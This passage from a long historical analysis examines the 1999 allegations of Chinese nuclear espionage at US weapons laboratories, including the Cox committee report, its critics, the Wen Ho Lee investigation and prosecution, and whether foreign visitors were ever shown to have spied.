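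The last row of the table is the most important for the dispute over visitors. The analysts attributed China's progress to six sources: espionage, contact with American and other scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the media, declassified US information, and China's own work. They listed contact with scientists separately from espionage, so they did not treat all such contact as spying. They also did not specify where it happened, so the category would include conversations in Beijing as well as at Los Alamos. A senior intelligence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* (1999) said the experts did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or had picked up the information from scientists' slips at conferences and other gatherings. The analysts, who had the best access to the evidence, therefore did not give even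 a rough estimate of what China had gained from visits.

In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), Jeremiah's panel called for a separate assessment of formal and informal contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. The panel warned that concern about secrets should not obscure what the United States gained from those contacts on matters such as weapons safety and proliferation.

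Officials who knew the case well disagreed about how serious it was. Notra Trulock, who had led DOE's inquiry, told a Senate committee that the loss was comparable to the Soviet theft of atomic bomb plans from Los Alamos in the 1940s. Edward Curran, DOE's head of counterintelligence, agreed that there had been a breach but said its extent was still unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* reported that the House committee had relied heavily on Trulock.

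### The Cox committee and the seven warheads

The House created the committee on 18 June 1998, mainly because of allegations that two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had improperly given China technical help after failed rocket launches. Its mandate also covered other transfers of technology to China (Smith, McLoughlin and Boesman, *Technology Transfer to China*, 1999). Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report on 30 December 1998 and released a public version of about 900 pages on 25 May 1999.

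The nuclear chapter was a late addition. John Spratt, one of the Democrats, said in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that committee staff learned of the W88 loss only in mid-October 1998. The members heard testimony on it at two hearings, on 12 November and 16 December. Spratt considered the record on this subject much thinner than the one on the satellite companies.

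On this evidence, the committee stated that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads: the W56, W62, W70, W76, W78, W87 and W88. These included every warhead then deployed on American intercontinental missiles. The list appears to combine two sources. The walk-in's document covered the W88 and five others, and US officials had known since the late 1970s that China had obtained design information on the seventh, the W70, from Livermore. The committee used the words "design information" for the W88 and the vaguer "technical information" for the other five in the document. When the committee finished its work, neither DOE nor the FBI had begun to investigate how China learned about those five.

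The committee could describe some of its other evidence only in outline. US intelligence reported in 1996 that China had stolen neutron bomb technology a second time, and the committee referred to another theft from a weapons laboratory in the mid-1990s that it was not allowed to identify. It also had a confession from Peter Lee, a scientist who had worked at Los Alamos, that he had given Chinese weapons scientists classified information on simulating nuclear explosions with lasers.

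The committee described China's gains more boldly than Walpole's team in some places and just as cautiously in others. It wrote that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own", but also that China "may have" acquired blueprints, and that nobody knew the full extent of the losses or how good China's own designers were. Garwin and Panofsky (1999), two physicists who had long advised the government, called the claim of parity incorrect in a newspaper article, *Nuclear Secrets*.

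The members agreed less than their unanimous vote suggests. According to The New York Review of Books, Norman Dicks, the senior Democrat, went along with the broad conclusions because he thought doing so could push DOE to tighten its lax security and keep Republicans from using the report for partisan attacks.

### What the committee wrote about visitors

In discussing foreign visitors, the committee mostly described opportunities for espionage. Visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans "outside of official meetings", and their presence at the laboratories made it easier to target weapons scientists. Foreigners, including students, could use unclassified parts of the laboratories' computer systems, and no procedure would have caught an employee moving classified files there. DOE's counterintelligence staff had no way to identify or review the thousands of foreigners who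 visited or worked at the weapons laboratories. Laboratory scientists once met foreign counterparts at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to get around their own security procedures.

In some passages, the committee went further and accused visitors of trying to collect secrets. It described a "mosaic" approach, in which many people each gather small pieces of information for specialists in China to put together. It also wrote that Chinese scientists used elicitation when they met Americans, showing that they already knew something about a US design to "prime the pump" and hoping the American would correct or complete it. It singled out official delegations too, writing that senior managers of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, made at least two trips to US weapons laboratories in the mid-to-late 1990s "to acquire information and collect intelligence".

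Only one passage claims that this worked. American scientists, the committee wrote, had passed on information through such exchanges that benefited China's weapons program. It put the examples of classified losses in its secret report, and the Clinton administration did not allow it to publish them. The incidents in the public version look like this:

| Incident | Where the information changed hands | Part played by foreign visitors |
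|---|---|---|
| W70 design, late 1970s | Taken from Livermore by an undisclosed route | None described |
| Peter Lee's disclosures, 1985 and 1997 | Lectures in China | None |
| A hint about a weapons problem | A lecture in China, during a laboratory exchange | None; the American was the visitor |
| W88 design | Unknown | The main suspect had hosted Chinese visitors |
| Trips by managers of the Chinese academy | US weapons laboratories | Accused of collecting, but the committee named nothing they obtained |

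In the third case, Chinese scientists pressed an American for the answer to a nuclear weapons problem. The American knew which parts were classified but offered an analogy instead of declining to answer, and saw at once that the listeners had understood. This good example of elicitation happened on a trip that an American laboratory had approved. The committee's list of Chinese methods also mostly describes the treatment of guests in China: paid travel, visits to ancestral homes, flattery, and banquets with a great deal of alcohol followed by technical questions.

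The W88 suspect's history as a host is also weak evidence. DOE had looked for suspects by comparing a list of people who worked on the warhead with a list of people who had traveled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. Anyone it found this way would have Chinese contacts, whether or not those contacts had anything to do with the loss.

### Cox's argument about cover

In April 1999, a few weeks before the public report appeared, Cox told the Los Angeles Times that visits by hundreds of Chinese scientists and officials each year gave spy handlers cover to meet their agents inside the laboratories. Dicks, who had taken part in the same investigation, disputed this account, saying "We didn't interview any of these spies."

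Cox was right about the numbers, since GAO's counts come to about 330 visits a year by Chinese citizens to Los Alamos and Sandia alone. The method he described is also feasible, because a scientific visit gives an agent an innocent reason to meet a handler. But a handler who comes to the laboratory leaves a name and a date in its files, which a foreign service can avoid by having the handler meet the agent at a conference abroad.

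Cox gave no example, and the accusation does not appear in the nuclear chapter of the public report. If he was relying on classified evidence, outsiders cannot assess it. Even if he was right, stricter background checks would have missed any handler with a clean record.

### The Stanford critique

The most detailed rebuttal was *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a set of four essays published that December by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, wrote about Chinese politics and nuclear doctrine, the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky about nuclear weapons, Marco Di Capua about the laboratory exchanges, and Lewis Franklin, a former intelligence expert, about missiles. Michael May, the editor, and Di Capua had an interest in the laboratories' reputation, because May had directed Livermore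 and Di Capua handled Chinese affairs there.

The critics argued that the committee's only published evidence for its claim that China had stolen warhead information was the walk-in, who had some data on one system. They accepted that his document would show Chinese access to classified information if it contained anything not already public, but it would not show where the leak had occurred. This seems correct about the W88 evidence, but it is too dismissive of the W70 case, in which the FBI had identified a suspect at Livermore.

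The critics wrote that nothing in the public report traced any Chinese weapon to American information, and that China was extremely unlikely to build a new generation of warheads from stolen information without further tests, which it had stopped in 1996. American designers thought stolen computer codes would not be enough either, because such codes are incomplete and tailored to their users. The neutron bomb was designed to stop massed tanks and was nearly irrelevant to China's position against the United States. The critics also pointed out that the committee was wrong to say the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, since it had deployed three types.

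The argument about testing applies to only part of the committee's claim. The committee also believed that China had used American information before and during its tests of 1992 to 1996, and a ban on later tests is irrelevant to that earlier use. Walpole's team, which had the classified evidence, thought some acceleration of China's weapons program was probable.

The critics wrote that the committee had not shown that unclassified exchanges caused any security lapse. They added that no report had presented evidence that Chinese scientific visitors behaved differently from American scientists abroad. They objected that the committee had nonetheless treated essentially all Chinese visitors as potential spies, which cast suspicion on Asian-born staff at American companies. Johnston argued in his essay that the committee had caricatured China as a country where a handful of Communist Party leaders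 direct everything, whereas most specialists describe ministries and the army bargaining and competing. If he is right, a Chinese scientist's trip abroad need not be part of a central plan, though an intelligence service can still question the scientist afterwards.

In *The Cox Report and the US*, a separate copy of his essay, Di Capua (1999) complained that the committee never discussed how the laboratories managed the risk of espionage. The American side had proposed the exchange program in 1994 to involve Chinese weapons scientists in verifying arms control treaties and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved every topic in advance, and counterintelligence officers took part throughout. The program employed two people at each of the three weapons laboratories. Its products included a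 joint demonstration of how to protect and account for nuclear materials and a bilingual primer on the subject. According to Di Capua, none of the discussions came close to anything that could help China build weapons.

This defense is strong, but it covers only a small program. Most foreigners at the laboratories came through the ordinary visitor program, which had rarely checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors to Los Alamos and Sandia. The critics praised the best-supervised contacts and said much less about the rest. An approved list of topics also controls only the official part of a meeting, and the committee was worried about the conversations outside it.

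Franklin's essay on the satellite companies found no credible evidence of Chinese theft in the launch investigations. The critics also made mistakes. Walpole's team wrote in 1999 that nobody could determine the full extent of China's gains, and Jeremiah's panel reviewed that finding. The critics' summary wrongly attributes it to a 1998 committee under Jeremiah.

The physicist Gordon Prather also questioned the committee's findings on espionage, but he criticized the exchanges. He blamed the Clinton administration for bringing Chinese weapons scientists into contact with the laboratories at all, and for declassifying so much weapons information that spying was unnecessary.

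### The committee's reply

Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director and counsel, answered the Stanford critics in *The "Panofsky" Critique and the Cox Committee Report*. A bibliography by PDA, a defense-policy research project, attributes the document to Cox's office. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rostow maintained that the committee's report was valuable and factually accurate, and explained that almost all of its important findings rested on classified information. He described the critique as an attempt to encourage debate and to restate its authors' views on relations with China.

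The claim of factual accuracy is hard to reconcile with the error about the neutron bomb. The remark about the critics' views on China, even if true, does not address what they wrote about evidence. The appeal to classified information is more serious, and May had conceded in his introduction that the justification for some of the committee's conclusions might be secret. Cox made a similar appeal when a columnist criticized the report's treatment of Chinese espionage. In his letter in *Debate Over Cox Report*, he objected that the column implied members of both parties had deliberately ignored the classified evidence.

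Outsiders can test this defense by looking at what other people with access to the secrets concluded. Tenet stated that Walpole's team held nothing back, and its assessment drew on the most sensitive intelligence and law enforcement information. The team confirmed that espionage had occurred, but could not tell how much it had contributed or whether China had any blueprints. Jeremiah's panel agreed, and so, on balance, did the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in June 1999. The classified evidence supports the committee's claim that espionage occurred, but it evidently did not persuade these other readers of the committee's broader claims.

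### What later evidence changed

The assumption that the secrets came from the weapons laboratories soon weakened. In April 1999 the FBI widened its investigation beyond Los Alamos. By October 2000, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese espionage had acquired more classified information about missile technology, including the heat shield, than about nuclear weapons. Investigators turned to the Pentagon, its facilities and its contractors, where DOE's visitor program did not apply. If these reports are right, much of the loss would have occurred even with perfect vetting of visitors to Los Alamos.

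Other evidence concerns China's own abilities. The Chinese government replied to the committee in July 1999 that it had mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturization of warheads by itself, but it had an interest in saying so and gave no technical detail. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, gave a fuller account in a book manuscript that became public knowledge in 2001. Chinese scientists had told him they began work on small warheads in the 1970s but lacked the supercomputers to succeed until a test on 25 September 1992. Stillman believed they had made important advances without espionage.

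His sources had an obvious reason to deny spying. Their timetable does not rule out help from American information, because the successful test came four years after the date on the walk-in's report. But if they were already working on small warheads in the 1970s, a sudden improvement in the 1990s is weaker evidence of theft than the committee supposed. The scholar Hui Zhang wrote in 2025 that nobody had ever explained the walk-in's intentions, according to the encyclopedia article *Cox Report*.

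The best-supported claim of 1999 is that China had some classified information about the W88 and probably benefited from it. Little evidence supports the claim that Chinese designs were on a par with American ones, and it is plausible but unproven that the W88 information leaked from a weapons laboratory. The evidence about foreign visitors is weaker still. The committee showed that visitors had opportunities for espionage and said it had secret examples of successful elicitation, but it publicly described no case of a foreign visitor obtaining a classified fact at an American laboratory.

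## Espionage cases at Los Alamos and Livermore

Unlike audits and damage assessments, an espionage investigation tries to establish what one person gave away, to whom and where. Few of the laboratory cases established this. The best documented is that of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of giving China the W88 design and who pleaded guilty to a different offense. Two official inquiries examined how the government had handled his case. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, led one for the Justice Department and delivered the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), known as the Bellows report, in May. The Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight conducted the other and issued its *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001).

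### Lee's first investigation, 1982 to 1984

Lee was born in Taiwan in 1939, became a US citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. From 1982 he worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, on the computer codes used to develop them.

The FBI came across Lee by accident in December 1982, when he telephoned a former Livermore employee whom it suspected of passing secrets to China and whose calls it was recording. Lee said he thought he could find out who had "squealed" on the man. When agents questioned him the following year, he denied having tried to contact the suspect. He later explained that he had thought the man was in trouble for sending papers to Taiwan's representatives in Washington, as Lee himself had done. Lee's papers were unclassified, but they fell under export controls and were stamped to forbid foreign dissemination. The FBI knew the official who received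 them as an intelligence collector, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight, though it is unclear whether Lee had any reason to know this.

The FBI then sent Lee to meet the suspect. It gave Lee a polygraph test in January 1984, considered his answers satisfactory and closed the case in March. In the Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, Bellows and his colleagues called this first investigation competent. They faulted the FBI only for never formally telling DOE what it had learned. Formal notice might have led DOE to revoke Lee's security clearance, which he kept for another 15 years.

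### The 1994 delegation

In 1994 a Chinese delegation that included a high-ranking nuclear weapons scientist visited Los Alamos. According to unclassified accounts repeated by the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight, the scientist greeted Lee and let the others present know that Lee had helped China's nuclear work. Lee had traveled to Beijing on laboratory business in 1986 and 1988 and visited the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons. He had filed reports in which he claimed to list all the Chinese scientists he met there, but he had omitted this one. The FBI then opened a new inquiry.

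The Lee case comes closest to a leak through a visitor in his dealings with scientists from the Beijing institute when they were at Los Alamos. The FBI learned that Lee had discussed unclassified hydrodynamics codes, programs that calculate how materials flow, with them. It also had a report that he had given them software and calculations, and it believed that China was using certain codes to which Lee had unique access. If he did hand over something secret, he may have done so during a visit to the lab, but he had the same opportunity on his two trips to Beijing. Prosecutors never charged him with giving the visitors anything.

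The delegation's visit did expose Lee, who had not reported the relationship. The FBI might never have asked about it if the greeting had taken place in Beijing, where his American colleagues would not have seen it. A visit can give a foreign service a chance to talk to an employee, but it also lets the employee's colleagues see them talking.

Lee's wife, Sylvia, who also worked at the laboratory, had more contact with visitors than he did. She had volunteered as a hostess when Chinese delegations first came to Los Alamos in 1980, and had apparently grown closer to them than anyone else there had. The FBI obtained a 1987 note in which she asked a colleague to check whether three laboratory reports were unclassified and to send them to the Beijing institute's deputy director. Senators who reviewed the case listed the note among the grounds for suspicion. The note is ambiguous evidence, because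 an employee who wanted to leak secrets would be unlikely to ask for a classification check first. The FBI acknowledged that she had also assisted the government.

The FBI suspended its brief inquiry in November 1995 because DOE was conducting its own and Lee was emerging as a central figure.

### How DOE's inquiry arrived at one couple

DOE divided its work on the W88 into two parts. A panel of weapons designers and intelligence analysts first judged whether China had obtained classified information, and concluded that it had, to a limited extent. DOE's intelligence office then began an "administrative inquiry" to find out where the information had come from. The Attorney General's Review Team's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* describes the inquiry in detail and calls it "woefully inadequate".

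The trouble began when the FBI left the inquiry to DOE, whose intelligence office had a single investigator. DOE notified the FBI at least three times in 1995, and Bellows's team thought the FBI should have taken over by that September. Instead, the FBI lent DOE one experienced agent, who worked on the case for only a few weeks.

DOE then misinformed the FBI about what the panel had found. Government censors blacked out the wording, but the Attorney General's Review Team wrote that the error left the FBI "investigating the wrong crime" for years. The Senate subcommittee's account suggests that the error concerned how much China had obtained. DOE's investigators believed that American secrets explained China's progress in warhead design, so they were looking for someone who had handed over the whole W88 design. That pointed to one person at the laboratory that had designed the warhead. But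 the pieces of information that China demonstrably had could have come from several people in several places.

The investigators planned to list employees with access to W88 information, employees who had traveled to China, and Chinese visitors to the laboratories, and then look for links. They made four trips in eight months. At Los Alamos, they found 70 employees who had been to China, then narrowed the list to those who also had access to the W88. To keep the inquiry secret, they interviewed only three people besides the counterintelligence officers assisting them. One of the three, a Los Alamos employee, thought they were looking at too few places and tried to explain how widely design information spreads while a warhead is in development. The review team did not find this point in any draft it saw.

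Whole sites dropped out along the way:

- The investigators had planned to examine Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, but never went there.
- They left out DOE headquarters on the ground that questions there would alert people.
- A colleague expected them to look at Sandia's records, but their notes contain no sign that they did.
- They ruled out Livermore because a scientist there gave them a date in answer to what he took to be a different question. Another Livermore employee had searched one vault for W88 papers, although he estimated that the laboratory's vaults might hold over a hundred thousand documents.

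Editing narrowed the report further. The version that DOE's investigator signed was 89 pages long and warned that the team still had to review records at several other locations. The version that the FBI received on 28 May 1996 had 41 pages and four attachments. It no longer included that warning or the FBI agent's plan for further work, and it moved a third suspect to a list of anomalies. It still claimed that Lee was the only person identified with the opportunity, the motive and legitimate access. His supposed motive was to raise his standing with senior Chinese officials. The Attorney General's Review Team pointed out that anyone who betrays secrets to a country is likely to gain favor there, so this motive excluded nobody.

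Two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of Wen Ho and Sylvia Lee, and no one else. An FBI supervisor who later took a post in Albuquerque called DOE's report "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be three hundred suspects.

The Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight was less critical of DOE. It noted that the report still described other employees as possible suspects and urged the FBI to take the lead. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson argued in 1999 that the two agencies had agreed on the limits of the inquiry. This shifts some of the blame, but DOE still presented a starting point as a conclusion, and the FBI, whose job was to test it, accepted it. By September 1999 the government had separated the W88 case from Lee's and started looking for the source again.

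### The files Lee copied

While investigators looked for a W88 leak, Lee was copying other weapons files. In 1993 and 1994 he gathered them into 19 collections on the laboratory's classified computer system, moved them to its open system, which was accessible from the internet, and copied 17 of the collections onto nine portable tapes. The files totaled 806 megabytes, which the Senate subcommittee estimated at more than 400,000 pages. He made another tape in 1997, during the FBI's full investigation of him.

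The subcommittee described the material as Secret and Confidential, while the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was not classified at the time. They seem to differ because Los Alamos provisionally marked bulk computer data of this kind to be protected as if it were secret until someone reviewed it, and officials assigned the formal levels to Lee's files later. Either way, Lee later admitted knowing that he was not allowed to take the tape covered by his plea outside X Division's perimeter.

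Officials missed several chances to discover the copying:

- **1993.** A monitoring program that looked for unusual computer use flagged Lee's transfers. The program flagged about 180 users in an average week, and nobody told DOE's counterintelligence staff or the FBI about him.
- **November 1996.** The FBI asked to see Lee's computer. He had signed a form consenting to monitoring in April 1995, but it was not in his security or personnel file, and DOE's counterintelligence team leader at the laboratory did not know of it. FBI lawyers therefore decided that they needed a warrant.
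- **August 1997.** The Justice Department refused to take the FBI's request for a surveillance order to the secret court that handles intelligence cases.
- **December 1998.** DOE's contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and wrongly reported that he had passed, so the FBI nearly closed the case. Lee later told investigators that the tapes were in his office that day.

Both inquiries criticized the 1997 refusal. Bellows's team found that the FBI's application met the legal standard on its face, but that it repeated DOE's misstatements about the loss, so in hindsight no court should have received it. The FBI could have made a better case, because it had left out two facts about a 1994 incident that might have persuaded the department's lawyers by themselves.

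Lee also kept his access to secrets throughout, at first because the FBI insisted on it so that he would not learn of the investigation. According to a DOE memo quoted by the Attorney General's Review Team, removing his clearance would also have warned him, and there was no direct evidence against him. Leaving a suspect's access in place is normal when agents are watching him, but the FBI had neither surveillance nor a tap on Lee. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave Lee's access in place. DOE did nothing until December 1998. Until then Lee could use a vault with 50,000 classified documents. Both agencies also overlooked the harm he could do from his own workstation, which the review team considered an equally serious danger.

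Investigators discovered the copying after Lee signed a form on 5 March 1999 allowing the FBI to search his office. Los Alamos fired him on 8 March. Lee had a clearance and an account, so he needed no visitor's help to copy the files. Leaving them on the open system made them easier for outsiders to reach, including any foreign visitors with accounts there, but no public evidence shows that anyone else opened them.

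### Fifty-nine counts and an apology

On 10 December 1999 the government arrested Lee on 59 counts, none of them for espionage. According to a speaker in the Congressional Record (2000), 39 counts came under the Atomic Energy Act and alleged that he meant to injure the United States and help a foreign country. Ten others accused him of unlawfully obtaining defense information, and ten of keeping it. The Atomic Energy Act counts carried a possible life sentence.

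At a bail hearing that month, Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". Judge James Parker kept Lee in jail, where he spent all but one hour of each week in solitary confinement. Parker asked prosecutors to find ways to ease these conditions and was disappointed by their slow response. By August 2000 he had seen much more evidence and ordered Lee's release, but the government kept resisting it.

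The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Lee pleaded guilty to count 57 a few weeks later, on 13 September. He admitted that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to copy a file relating to national defense onto a tape, and had kept the tape where he knew he was not allowed to have it. The government dropped the other 58 counts. Lee was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, and he agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days and to explain what he had done with seven tapes. The tapes were still missing when the Senate subcommittee reported in December 2001.

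Parker then told him, "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee, for the unfair manner you were held". The apology was for Lee's detention before trial, which Parker felt the executive branch had misled him into ordering. People often remember it as an exoneration, but Parker also called the offense serious, thought that 278 days was not an unjust punishment for it, and said that Lee had faced some risk of conviction at trial. He added that the plea came shortly before the government was due to hand over a large volume of documents, and that the public would now not learn why the government had acted as it did.

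Attorney General Janet Reno said at a press conference that she deeply regretted the judge's view but had acted on the evidence and the law, according to a Department of Justice transcript. Democracy Now! reported that she and Freeh later told senators they would probably have won at trial and had settled for fear of exposing secrets. But the government's behavior makes the original alarm hard to believe. It waited nine months after learning of the downloads before it arrested Lee, and it did not even apply for electronic surveillance of him in that time, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight.

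### The charge of ethnic profiling

In affidavits quoted in The Nation's *Trulock Is Source of Botched Lee Case*, two former counterintelligence officials accused the government of singling Lee out because of his ancestry. Robert Vrooman, who had headed counterintelligence at Los Alamos, believed investigators had ignored other people with the same access because Lee was ethnic Chinese. Charles Washington, a former acting head of counterintelligence at DOE, wrote that Notra Trulock, the department's intelligence chief, had improperly targeted Lee because of his race and national origin.

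Both official inquiries rejected the charge of racism. The Attorney General's Review Team found that Lee's name first appeared in DOE's papers on the case in June 1995, on a handwritten list that was not limited to Chinese surnames. His name then kept coming up because of his contact with the earlier Livermore suspect and because the FBI already had an inquiry open on him. The team found many serious problems in the DOE inquiry but wrote, "Racism was not among them." The Senate subcommittee called the allegations unfounded and attributed the suspicion to Lee's own conduct.

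The documents complicate these conclusions. DOE's June 1995 plan proposed to begin by identifying US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design, and called this a logical starting point. The review team found no evidence that investigators had examined only Chinese Americans. But ancestry also figured in the FBI's 1997 case for surveillance. According to a later summary by two senators, one of the grounds was that Chinese intelligence concentrates on recruiting ethnic Chinese living abroad.

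The officials' answer explains well how Lee became a suspect, since anyone who had offered to help a suspected spy, lied about it and concealed a contact with a foreign weapons scientist would have attracted attention. It is less convincing on why investigators dropped everyone else. Vrooman complained about the people nobody investigated, and Bellows agreed that the government should have investigated them. Bellows blamed careless work, but bias could have produced the same short list, and the published record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

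### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

Lee was still in jail when X Division had another security failure. In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to a vault to secure its contents and found two hard drives missing. The drives held classified data for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, the federal specialists who would have to find and disarm a stolen or improvised nuclear weapon. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell DOE. In mid-June searchers found the drives behind a photocopier in X Division, in an area they had already searched.

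The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and prosecutors charged nobody. An employee had probably mislaid the drives, or removed them and been afraid to admit it. The vault was restricted to people with clearances, so a visitor on an unclassified assignment is very unlikely to have taken them. The episode still shows that the laboratory kept poor track of its portable media, a year after the Lee scandal had made the subject notorious.

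### The other laboratory cases

In 1982, Lee telephoned Gwo-Bao Min, a Taiwan-born scientist who had worked at Livermore. Investigators suspected Min of giving China information about the W70, the neutron warhead. He lost his job, but prosecutors never charged him because they lacked the evidence. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, wrote that the FBI's investigation began in "perhaps" 1986. That must be too late, since the FBI was already recording calls to Min in December 1982. No public source shows how the information left Livermore, and no court has found that Min took it.

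The case against Peter Lee, who is not related to Wen Ho Lee, is firmer because he confessed. In January 1985, while visiting China, he told Chinese nuclear scientists about his classified work at Los Alamos on simulating thermonuclear explosions with lasers. In 1997, while working for the defense contractor TRW, he lectured at the Beijing weapons institute on radar that could track submarines, and failed to disclose the lectures. His lawyer said he had wanted to help Chinese scientists and improve his reputation in China. Peter Lee pleaded guilty in December 1997 and received a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993 and partly because the Navy did not want to discuss the radar in open court.

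Another case involved a member of Livermore's own counterintelligence staff, William Cleveland, a former FBI agent who had led the investigation of Min. He resigned in April 2003, after the FBI arrested Katrina Leung, a paid FBI informant with whom he had had a relationship. Investigators suspected that Leung was also working for China, and she had allegedly told China about the Min investigation in 1990. Livermore said it had no information that any of its secrets had been compromised. A judge dismissed the main charges against Leung in 2005, and she later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and to a tax offense.

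Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, an Argentine-born US citizen, worked as a physicist at Los Alamos until 1988. Two decades later he offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons and gave a long document containing restricted data to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He pleaded guilty in 2013, and a federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2015. Prosecutors did not allege that Venezuela's government had sought or received anything.

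Turab Lookman, another Los Alamos scientist, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his involvement with the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits researchers from abroad. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing any information, so his conviction is not evidence of a leak.

The damage that Soviet agents did during the Second World War is much better established. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos and passed information about the atomic bomb to Moscow. Hall and Greenglass were Americans, and Fuchs was a German-born British citizen who had come with Britain's scientific mission.

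| Case | Status and clearance | What left, and by what route | Outcome | Foreign visitor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1944–1946 | British scientist on assignment, with authorized access to secrets | Bomb design, which he gave to a Soviet courier | Confessed in 1950; 14-year sentence in Britain | He was himself a foreign national on assignment |
| Gwo-Bao Min, around 1980 | Livermore employee with a clearance | Suspected loss of W70 data; route not public | Lost his job; never charged | None known |
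| Peter Lee, 1985 and 1997 | Los Alamos scientist, later at a contractor; cleared | Talks to scientists in China | Guilty plea; a year in a halfway house | None; he was the visitor |
| Wen Ho Lee, 1993–1997 | Los Alamos employee with a clearance | Weapons files copied to an open network and tapes; no proven recipient | Guilty plea to one of 59 counts; 278 days | A 1994 delegation drew suspicion to him; no proven transfer |
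| Hard drives, 2000 | No suspect named; vault for cleared staff | Missing for weeks, then found on site | No charges | None known |
| Pedro Mascheroni, 2008–2009 | Former Los Alamos employee, once cleared | Document for an undercover FBI agent | Guilty plea; five years in prison | None |
| Turab Lookman, to 2018 | Los Alamos employee with a clearance | No disclosure alleged | Guilty plea to a false statement; probation and a fine | None known |

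### Testing the "no known instance" statement

In June 1999 a working group of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (1999), a panel of outside advisers, reported that there was "no known instance of a foreign visitor or assignee perpetrating espionage". It contrasted visitors with cleared employees, some of whom had compromised secrets. The public cases since the war fit this pattern. Peter Lee, Wen Ho Lee and Mascheroni all got their access through clearances, and no court has convicted a participant in the visitor program of taking secrets from either laboratory.

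The exception is Fuchs, a foreign national on a long assignment at Los Alamos who was one of the most damaging spies in the laboratory's history. His case does not refute the working group's statement, which was about a modern program of unclassified visits. Fuchs had also come as a trusted colleague from an allied government, with permission to know the secrets he gave away. His case is therefore a warning about foreigners with authorized access, but it provides little evidence about the risk from a visiting postdoctoral researcher in an open building.

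GAO's auditors received a briefing in 1997 on classified espionage cases in which foreign nationals "played a prominent role". This seems harder to reconcile with the working group's statement, but both can be true, because a foreign national can be prominent in a case without visiting a laboratory. The Chinese scientists who listened to Peter Lee were essential to what he did, and they were in China. A visitor could also have identified an employee for a foreign service to recruit, or asked the question that led to a disclosure, and the working group might still have said that the employee had "perpetrated" the espionage.

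Another possibility is that some of GAO's classified cases did involve visitors and that nobody told the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board working group. In the body of its report, the group wrote that it "heard of no known case", which would still be true because it describes what members learned from a review devoted mainly to policy. The summary's flat statement that no known instance existed would be false.

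The difference matters because the group relied on the unqualified version. It found no justification for more extreme security measures because there had been no known case. The absence of known cases supports that conclusion only if investigators would probably have noticed a visitor who was spying.

### Why known cases undercount successful spying

The W88 itself is proof that the list of cases is incomplete, because nobody has publicly identified the person who supplied that information.

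The cases that surfaced did so largely by luck. The FBI noticed Wen Ho Lee because he called a man whose phone it was tapping, and noticed him again because a Chinese scientist was indiscreet. No one noticed his copying for years, even though a computer had flagged it and the FBI was investigating him for much of that time. A more careful person with no earlier record would have been much harder to find.

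Suspected espionage also often never leads to a public case. Prosecutors had too little evidence to charge Min, and they limited the charges against Peter Lee partly because a trial would have revealed Navy secrets. Reno and Freeh gave a similar reason for settling with Wen Ho Lee. Counterintelligence services may prefer to watch a foreign agent or feed him false information rather than arrest him, and such operations stay classified.

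These problems affect employees and visitors alike, but visitors are probably harder to catch because they go home. An employee who spies stays within reach of American investigators for years and leaves behind travel reports, computer logs and security interviews. The W88 inquiry was also more likely to identify an employee because it drew its suspects from a comparison of staff lists. Chinese visitors appeared in the attachments as possible contacts, but a visitor who had drawn out a fact in conversation and flown home would not have been on the list of suspects.

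The lack of a public case is compatible with no successful spying by visitors and also with a fair amount of it, because nobody knows how likely such spying is to become public. Suppose that ten visitors each obtained a secret, and that each had a 10 percent chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that none of them would become known is about 35 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). With 30 such visitors, it falls to about 4 percent. If each visitor's chance of becoming known were only 2 percent, all 30 would remain unknown more than half the time.

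No public case shows a foreign visitor carrying secrets home, which makes spying by visitors on a very large scale less likely. American intelligence can learn of successful spying without catching the visitor in the act, through a defector, an intercepted message or a stolen document, as it did with the W88. If visitors had regularly carried secrets home over several decades, some of that evidence should have pointed to one of them. Officials may have such a case in their files that they have not made public.

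## The expert reviews of 1999

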